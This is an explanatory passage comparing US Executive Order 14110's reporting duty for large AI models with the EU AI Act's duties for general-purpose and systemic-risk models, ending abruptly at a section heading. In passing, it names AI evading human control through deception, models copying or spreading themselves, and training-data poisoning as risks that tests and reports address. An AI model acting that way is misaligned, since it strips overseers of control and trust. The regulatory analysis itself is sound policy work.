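# US Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models compared

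## The two instruments and the terms they use

Executive Order 14110 (the order) was a directive on artificial intelligence that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The EU AI Act (the Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a European Union law of 13 June 2024. Both include rules for the companies that build the largest AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The order required the US Commerce Department to make those companies report how they trained, secured and tested their models. The Act requires the companies to test their models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Act is still in force, and the EU amended it in July 2026.

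### What each text contains

The rules for large models take up little of either text. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, the official printing, and the reporting duty for model developers fits on one of them. The rest sets out eight principles, on subjects ranging from workers and privacy to American leadership abroad, and assigns tasks with deadlines. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. The State Department and the US aid agency had a year to write a handbook on AI in global development. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, divides the same text more finely in *Tracking U.S. Executive Action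 on AI* and counts 150 requirements.

Most of the Act concerns AI systems rather than AI models. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product that people use. ChatGPT, for example, was a system that ran on the model GPT-4. Legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* describes the Act as product safety law at heart. The Act treats AI systems like toys or machines that manufacturers must make safe, and its rules get stricter as the risk rises. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices at the top of the risk scale, including social scoring. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, are one level below, and companies must meet detailed requirements for them.

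The first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. According to Smuha, the EU added some because of the spread of generative AI after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The chapter on these models has six articles, out of 119 in the amended text according to *Explore the EU AI Act*, an online edition of the law. Provisions on supervision and fines for these models are elsewhere in the Act.

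### How an executive order binds

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the departments and agencies under the president's control. The US Constitution does not mention such orders. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a legal guide for members of Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it draws on a power that the president holds under the Constitution or that Congress has granted. A president can therefore tell a department how to use the powers it already has, but will nearly always need a statute to put a new duty on private companies in the US.

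The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert the effects of a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. A few years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes. Courts still use the scale from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, in which a president's power is greatest where Congress has authorised the action, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where the president acts against Congress's will.

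Most of Executive Order 14110 raised little difficulty of this kind because it instructed the government itself. However, its definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulatory agencies, which the president could only encourage to take part.

The order's demands on companies relied on powers that Congress had already granted. The reporting duty for model developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to call for rules on US cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. Neither demand applied to companies directly. The order said the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" the developers' reports, so a developer's obligation came through the Commerce Department and could extend no further than the statute allowed.

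The order's final section also barred anyone from going to court to enforce the order against the government or anyone else. A president can generally revoke any earlier executive order, although Congress can prevent this by writing the order's content into law. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*, an early 2024 comparison of the two texts, described easy revocation as one of the order's key weaknesses.

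### How an EU regulation binds

A regulation is a type of EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes it. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of member state governments, must then agree on a text. For the Act, this process took more than three years. Parliament and Council reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament formally endorsed the text on 13 March 2024, the Council did so on 21 May, and it was published on 12 July.

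Once in force, an EU regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" under Article 288 of the *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2012). Companies must therefore comply without any national parliament having to pass a law first. A directive, by contrast, sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law to reach it. The European Union's *Types of legislation* gives the example of the directive on single-use plastics, which obliges every member state to cut their use but lets each one decide how. A regulation can also create rights for individuals, who can rely on it directly in national courts (EUR-Lex, *European Union regulations*). Executive Order 14110 expressly gave individuals no such rights.

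Smuha gives two reasons why the EU acted. Existing law left gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU feared that member states would fill those gaps with national rules, which would split the single European market. The Act's form suited the second reason, because one text that applies across the EU prevents such a split.

The Act also applies directly to companies outside Europe. It places its model duties on the "provider". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online text, defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A Californian company that offers its model to customers in Germany is therefore a provider.

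An EU law can be in force well before its duties apply, and the Act's duties start in stages over several years. To change them, Parliament and Council must pass another regulation. They did so on 8 July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Amending the Act is thus slower than revoking an executive order, but the Act is still open to political change.

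### Weights, compute and red-teaming

The models at issue are very large mathematical functions. A model's answer to a question depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts step by step until the outputs are good. Large models have billions of weights. A thief would want them because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without its developer.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored as a few digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10^23. The order and the Act define a floating-point operation in the same words, but the order's thresholds also count operations on whole numbers. Compute matters to regulators because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, as Brookings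 notes, and both texts use it to identify the models that need attention. The Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the order's was 10^26 operations.

Such numbers are hard to picture. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation every second, day and night, they would need about 40 million years to reach 10^25. A data centre is rather quicker. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster of that size, at full speed, would get through 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. (A FLOP measures an amount of work. Speed is a separate quantity, in operations per second.)

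Red-teaming is structured testing in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a model fail or cause harm, in order to find its flaws. They may try to get harmful or discriminatory answers out of the model, or look for behaviour that its developers did not foresee. The order used the term "red-teaming", while the Act uses "adversarial testing".

### The models each text covers

The order defined the term "dual-use foundation model", where "dual-use" means that the same abilities can serve peaceful and hostile ends. The term covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (in effect, weights), that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear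 weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still counted, even if its developer had trained it to refuse to help with weapons.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth rather than its danger, as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An upper tier covers dangerous models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under *Article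 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

Systemic risks under the Act include harm to public health, safety and public security, much as in the order, but also harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Large-scale discrimination could therefore be a systemic risk. The order also dealt with discrimination, but not in its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

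Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration*, a law firm's list of presidential actions, includes an order of 29 September 2026 that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in executive branch communications where the law permits. The order does not change the statutory definition of AI, on which the 2023 order relied.

### The agencies and the dates

Two agencies in the US Commerce Department had roles under the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which mainly handles export control, collected the companies' reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance, had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming. Developers were then to use these as the basis for the tests they reported.

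The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It has no legal powers of its own, because under Article 3 every mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, therefore describes the Commission as "acting through" the office. National authorities in the member states supervise compliance with most of the Act's other rules.

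The EU dates below follow the Act's legislative record and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendments.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the order |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree informally on the Act |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
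| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |
| July 2025 | The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models appears |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties start to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent starts to apply |

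The two texts were in force together for less than six months, from August 2024 to January 2025. The EU's duties for large models began to apply more than half a year after the order ended, so no company ever had to satisfy both sets of model rules at once. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply with the EU duties, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

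## The US duty to report under a defence statute

Section 4.2(a) of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from the developers of the largest models. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" if they were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models".

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

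A dual-use foundation model had to be large, broadly trained, and either good at dangerous tasks or easy to modify to become so. The full definition in the Federal Register adds that the model was applicable across a wide range of contexts and was generally trained by self-supervision, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting the next word of a text.

Almost any large language model meets the conditions on size, breadth and training, so the condition on dangerous tasks mainly determined which models the order covered. Two of the order's three examples of such tasks, weapons and cyberattacks, involve people misusing a model. The third, evading human control through deception, concerns the model's own behaviour. The order introduced these examples with "such as", so the condition could also cover other serious dangers.

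Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was based on compute because a developer can estimate compute before training, but cannot be sure how well a model performs at dangerous tasks until it has trained and tested the model.

### What developers had to report

A developer had to report all current and planned work on such models and describe the physical and digital protections that kept the training process safe from "sophisticated threats". For example, an attacker who adds altered text to the training data may be able to change how the finished model behaves.

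The developer had to report who owned and who possessed the model's weights. These can be different companies, as when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud company's servers. The developer also had to describe how it protected the weights from theft.

On red-teaming, a developer had to report how its model performed in tests based on guidance from NIST, the government's standards institute. With the results came a description of any measures the company had taken to meet safety objectives, such as changes that made the model do better on the tests. Until NIST issued its guidance, developers had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

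- help for terrorists and other non-state actors who want biological weapons
- the discovery of software flaws and the development of ways to exploit them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself

Section 4.2(a) also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models on it.

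### No duty to test, fix or ask

The order did not require companies to run red-team tests. Developers had to report the results of "any" relevant testing, so a developer that had done none had no results to report. Similarly, they had to report any safety measures they had taken, but the order did not require them to take any. A company that found its model gave good advice on making a biological weapon, and did nothing about it, would have met its duty under section 4.2(a) by reporting this to the government.

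Section 4.2(a) did not require developers to get permission, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to delay a training run, attach conditions to it or keep a finished model off the market. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a client briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, also describes the later draft rule as limited to reporting. But the firm expected the reports to shape further policy, possibly including licensing controls.

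The duty may still have encouraged some testing as a side effect, since few companies would want to tell the government that they had not tested their models. The EU AI Act, by contrast, directly requires testing and risk reduction.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The order invoked the Defense Production Act as a whole, without naming a specific provision. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, inferred from the order's language and the Commerce Department's later statements that the order relied mainly on section 705. BIS, the department's export control agency, confirmed this two months later.

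The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and three of its original seven parts, called titles, are still in use. Title I lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production of critical goods. Title VII contains various other powers, including the power under section 705 to gather information.

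The titles differ greatly in practice. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the statute to make the AI developer Anthropic supply its model on the Pentagon's terms. Law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and calls this an enormous escalation from the order's use of Title VII. Rozenshtein adds that the order's precedent makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the statute does not cover AI at all.

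Section 705(a), codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. These powers cover any person, as far as their use is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the statute. Wilful refusal to comply is a crime.

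The section also limits this power. Before the government uses it, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The government must also keep the information confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence.

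The statute gives this power to the president, who delegated it to the Commerce Department in a 2012 executive order. The department then delegated it to BIS. The statute is also temporary. Congress has renewed and amended it dozens of times, and nearly all of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. The reporting duty had no end date, but when the order appeared, the powers it relied on were due to expire in September 2025. Congress later extended them to September 2026, according to Rozenshtein.

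### How BIS connected safety tests with defence production

The statute is meant to ensure that US industry can supply what the national defence needs. Its definition of national defence includes military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS therefore had to explain why a company's safety tests on a chatbot mattered to the supply of defence goods, and did so when it proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024.

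BIS started from the defence industrial base, meaning the companies that make products for the military and other defence purposes. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI to improve manoeuvrability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar use it to separate signals from noise, and cybersecurity companies use it to detect attacks faster. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve such products further, and argued that American defence companies would have to adopt these models to stay competitive with foreign companies.

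From this BIS derived four needs for information:

- **Supply.** The government must know how many US companies are building such models, and what the models are like, to decide whether it should stimulate their development.
- **Reliability.** A weapon or vehicle that contains an unpredictable model could cause a fatal accident, so the government must know how developers train and test their models.
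- **Security.** An enemy could disable or manipulate a model, so the government must know which models are secure enough for defence products.
- **Hostile use.** Foreign adversaries or terrorists could use a model to develop weapons, so the government must know about any dangerous capabilities that developers have found.

The first three needs are those of a customer, since an army that buys a product containing a model has good reason to ask whether the model is available, reliable and secure. Hostile use is harder to fit into a statute on industrial supply, because the model is then a threat rather than a component. BIS made the connection through investment. It argued that knowing about a dangerous capability would help the government decide whether the defence industry needed money to counteract it, or whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. This justification is less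 direct than the other three, and the case for reporting red-team results on biological weapons depended heavily on it.

### The dispute over the statute

According to LawAI, Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups questioned whether the defence statute allowed the reporting duty. The Washington Times (2024) reported in March that the House Oversight Committee was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

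Mehra (2025) sets out the legal case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Mehra concedes that section 705 is broadly worded and that Biden could plausibly derive the reporting duty from it, but objects that the president may use the power only to enforce or administer the statute, and that the statute's purpose is to secure critical goods for the national defence.

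Mehra supports this reading with past uses of the statute. President Gerald Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and President Ronald Reagan used it to support research into fibre optics and microelectronics for weapons. During the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump used it to get ventilators and masks made. Each time, the country needed a physical product. Mehra argues that AI was not in short supply and that the order sought "abstract knowledge" more useful for writing future AI regulations than for producing or protecting any good. Mehra criticises presidents of both parties, also faulting Trump for using the statute to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic.

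Under the major questions doctrine, US courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in vague statutory language. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to an environmental regulator in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Mehra argues in the brief that courts might apply it to the order too, because detailed disclosures could be expensive and delay products.

Some of this criticism relies on the wrong part of the order. Mehra quotes the order's opening statement of purpose and its general principles to show that the reports served aims such as fighting fraud, bias and discrimination. But the reporting duty in section 4.2(a) has its own stated purpose, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. The argument about cost is also weak. Mehra gives no figure for the cost of compliance, and BIS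 expected the new reports to take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, about the workload of two or three full-time employees.

The statute offers the best reply to Mehra's main point. In 2003 Congress added a sentence to section 705(a) confirming that the president may collect information for "industry studies" of how well the US industrial base can support the national defence. Because such a study only produces knowledge, the absence of a shortage or of an order for goods does not make it unlawful. The sentence does not require an emergency either. LawAI considers two of the public arguments against the order "legally dubious": that the statute is about production rather than restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency.

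The industry-studies sentence gives less support for indefinite reporting, which was new. LawAI points out that earlier BIS surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time, and that the agency had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. LawAI also notes that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to collecting industrial data from companies under section 705 in peacetime, because he thought it would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans in business. That objection became much weaker in 2003, when Congress expressly approved industry studies without limiting them to wartime.

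The subject matter was also unusual. BIS surveys normally cover employment, supply chains, finances and research spending. Questions about who is building large models and how well developers protect them are fairly similar. A test of whether a model could help a terrorist is harder to describe as a study of industrial capability, although the statute's definition of national defence includes homeland security.

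In the brief, Mehra accepts that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order responded to specific foreign threats and was clearly connected to defence needs. On that view, much of the problem with section 4.2(a) was its justification, and a differently worded order could have collected some of the same information.

Other writers disagree about whether the statute should have a role in AI policy. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that Title VII was meant to be marginal and that using it to govern advanced AI models goes against that intention. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to the statute's growth in general and describes the statute as a tool for economic intervention under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Congress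 itself widened that definition, adding energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the statute one of the most important potential tools for governing AI and recommends updating it.

LawAI knew of no lawsuit against the reporting duty in July 2024, and the order ended six months later.

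### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent its first mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS did not name them. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had listed OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet among the companies that would have to report on future large models.

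The public learned little about the survey at first. According to LawAI, the Commerce Department had announced on social media by 29 January that companies had to report vital information, especially safety test results. The department had published no further details by July. After BIS described the survey in its draft rule in September, Mayer Brown concluded that it was probably what the White House had meant in January when it said that reporting had begun.

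### The proposed reporting procedure

The draft rule of September 2024 would have made the survey recurring. BIS never finalized it, but it is the most detailed record of how the agency intended to use the order.

The rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres were covered as well as businesses. A foreign developer with no presence in the US was not covered, even if it sold its model to American customers. The EU AI Act, by contrast, applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market.

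Each quarter, a covered person would have to email BIS if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a computing cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. The size of the run triggered this duty, so a company did not have to decide whether its model was dangerous before reporting and could not use that question as an excuse not to report.

The notice could be short, because BIS would ask for the details afterwards. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer BIS's questions. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to send a corrected version, and BIS could repeat this step until it was satisfied. The company would have seven days to answer questions that only clarified an earlier answer, though it could ask for more time.

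BIS would have to ask about the order's three subjects: training, weights and red-team results. It added a fourth, any other information on the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or on activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS presented this as a requirement of section 4.2(a)(i), but the order's list has no such item. The addition would have let BIS ask about almost any aspect of a model's safety, but BIS still could not have ordered a company to run a test or change a model.

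Companies that had completed the January survey would have to report only changes to their answers. A company that stopped doing large training runs would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report, until it had done so seven quarters in a row.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in September 2024, all of them technology companies with ample resources. The number could be zero because the compute threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". BIS expected the number to rise as the industry grew, unless it raised the thresholds. If all 15 companies had reported, the estimated 5,000 hours a year would have averaged about 333 hours each.

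The agency described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. This was a fair question, because a collection of reports on how every leading American developer protects its model weights would be useful to spies.

### An example: a training run in August

Suppose the rule had taken effect in early 2025, and an American company planned to start a training run above the threshold that August. Quarterly notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The January notice would cover plans up to 15 July, so it would not include the run. The April notice would cover plans up to 15 October, so the company would have to report the run by 15 April, more than three months before it began.

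The table follows the run from there. The dates on which BIS acts are invented, and the company's deadlines follow from them.

| Date in 2025 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The company notifies BIS of the August run |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | The company's 30 days to answer end |
| 10 June | BIS tells the company that one answer is incomplete |
| 24 June | The company's 14 days to correct it end |
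| 1 July | BIS asks the company to clarify another answer |
| 8 July | The company's seven days to clarify it end |
| 15 July | The company lists the run again in its next quarterly notice |
| August | Training starts |
| 15 October | The company reports the run as an activity of the past quarter |

By August, BIS would know about the run, the company's security measures and perhaps its test results on earlier models. BIS could not delay the start of the run, even if the answers raised concerns. If the run ended in September and no others were planned, the company would still have to send seven quarterly confirmations, the last on 15 July 2027.

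The notice period depended on how early the company planned the run. If it decided in May, its first notice would be due on 15 July, only weeks before training began. If it decided in late July and started in August, its first notice would not be due until 15 October. Such a late decision would be unusual because runs of this size need a lot of preparation, but the draft rule did not require notice between the quarterly dates.

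### Cloud companies with foreign customers

A foreign developer outside the US did not have to report under section 4.2(a), even if it trained its model on American computers. Section 4.2(c) instead told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

This duty rested instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The emergency in this case, declared in April 2015, concerned malicious cyber activity. BIS therefore did not need to connect the duty with defence production.

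The Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. It would require a cloud company to report within 15 days any transaction that resulted, or could result, in the training of such a model. The 15 days would start when the transaction took place or when the company learned of it. A company that deliberately avoided finding out would count as knowing.

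In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for the use of its computers. The investor must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a model of this kind. In another example, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the duty to report begins partway through training, when the model turns out to be more capable than planned.

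Each report would give the customer's identity, address, means of payment and internet addresses. It would state the estimated number of operations in the training run, the expected start and end dates, and the customer's arrangements for protecting the weights. It would also have to include any incident in the previous four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to weights or source code. A cloud company would have to get much of this information from its customer.

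The draft also covered foreign resellers, who rent computing capacity from American companies and resell it. A reseller would report to its American supplier within 15 days, and the supplier would forward the report to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller broke the rules and did not correct the violation, the supplier would have to suspend service to it. Section 4.2(a) had no comparable provision for cutting off a developer's access to computing power.

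In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, CSET researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the draft's identity checks on foreign customers as an important step. But they recommended that BIS delay the reports on model training until US allies had agreed to introduce matching rules. Without such rules, a foreign developer could avoid a report by renting computers in another country. In 2021, when the Commerce Department first consulted on restricting foreign customers' cloud accounts, some businesses and other respondents had similarly warned that those customers would move to providers based abroad.

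## The EU's binding duties for general-purpose models

Under the US plans, the US government would have learned of a foreign developer's training run from the American company that supplied the computers. The EU AI Act directly applies to foreign developers if they offer their models in the EU. Articles 53 and 54 set duties for providers of all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds four more for providers of systemic-risk models.

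### Placing a model on the EU market

A company becomes subject to these duties by placing a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained. Article 3 of the original law, archived in AGORA as *EU AI Act* (2024), defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the guidelines, a company can place a model on the market through a public download, a chatbot on a website, a copy on a customer's own computers, or an API (an interface that lets other companies'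 software use the model).

A website that only hosts another company's model for download is not the model's provider. But a developer can become a provider in the EU without selling anything there. Suppose a Canadian developer supplies its model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Portugal. Under the guidelines, the Canadian developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU. If it has, the Brazilian company becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

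The duties can also apply when a company uses its own model internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that a company that builds its own model into a system for its own use is exempt only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others, affects nobody's rights and does not involve a systemic-risk model. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use, in the text from AGORA, covers only use in the EU. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside its California offices therefore seems to be outside these rules. The US reporting duty, by contrast, applied once a company planned to develop such a model, whether or not it ever released it.

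### The two tiers

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's guidelines provide one. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute.

The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets it, but is not a general-purpose model because it does one narrow task. A model trained with less compute than the threshold is still general-purpose if it can competently do many different tasks.

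The upper tier consists of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower tier's threshold. Providers of these models must meet the duties of both tiers.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 contains four duties. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the consolidated text of July 2026, marks no changes to them from the Digital Omnibus.

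Providers must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this documentation covers the model's architecture, its training process and data, the computing resources used and the energy consumed. Providers have to hand it over only if the AI Office asks for it. National authorities can get it through the AI Office when they need it for their own supervision.

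The documentation must also describe how the provider tested the model and the results. But Article 53 does not expressly require any particular test, so the Act's rules for the lower tier resemble the US order, which called for the results of whatever testing a developer had done.

Providers must also give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. It must explain the model's capabilities and limitations, and include technical instructions and some information about the training data. Companies need this information to meet their own obligations under the Act. A firm that makes software for sorting job applications, for example, has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which is hard to do without knowing the underlying model's strengths and weaknesses. Unlike the documentation for the authorities, providers must supply this information without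 waiting for a regulator to request it.

According to Brookings, smaller European companies had worried about depending on a few large models, and civil society groups did not want these companies to bear duties better suited to the original developers. Article 53 still protects the provider's trade secrets but does not specify how much a provider may withhold to protect them.

The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis, unless the copyright holder has reserved this use. A newspaper might reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website. The policy must include ways to identify and respect such reservations using "state-of-the-art technologies", but the article does not name any. Providers can write one policy for all their models.

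Finally, providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. It must follow a template from the AI Office, which came out on 24 July 2025, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss. The duty applied nine days later. The summary is the only one of the four documents that the public can expect to see.

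Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative established in the EU, by written mandate, before they place a model on the market. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, supply information to the AI Office and cooperate with it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the law. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU for providers based elsewhere.

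Friedl (2025), in an article for the law firm Taylor Wessing, finds similar requirements in earlier EU rules on product safety, medical devices, personal data and online platforms.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative. In its guidelines, the European Commission draws on the Act's preamble to justify these exemptions. It says open models can contribute to research and economic growth and are already transparent, since anyone can inspect their weights and architecture.

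To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms, and it can proportionately restrict uses that endanger public safety. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users, so some models that their developers call "open" fall outside the exemption.

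The developer must not charge for the model either, and the guidelines define charging broadly. A model available only on the developer's own website, with paid advertising, does not count as free. A developer that collects users' personal data in return for access also loses the exemption, unless it needs the data strictly for security. Developers may charge for optional support.

Providers of open models that are exempt from other duties must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it, so both duties still serve a purpose.

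The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. Their providers must produce all the documentation and meet the four extra duties in Article 55, because transparency does not make a model safe. Anyone can download an open model and try to remove its safeguards, and the provider cannot take the copies back.

Section 4.6 of the US order also named the removal of safeguards as a security risk of models with widely available weights, but acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation". It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on what to do. The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) made no exception for open models. Both texts treated the largest open and closed models alike, but only the EU formally exempted smaller open models from duties that would otherwise apply.

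### The four duties for systemic-risk models

Article 55(1) sets out the four extra duties in fewer than 150 words (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Much of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. Providers that don't follow it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

#### Evaluating the model

Providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Because the state of the art changes, methods that were good enough for one model may not be good enough for a later one.

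*General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a 2024 study by Smith, Stanley and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, points out that the Act neither defines adversarial testing nor specifies which benchmarks to use. Article 55 also leaves open how often providers must test, whether outsiders must take part and what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

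The requirement to use standardised methods came before many standards existed. In its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledged that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods. It promised to take this into account when enforcing the rules and, if necessary, to work on a common approach.

#### Assessing and reducing systemic risks

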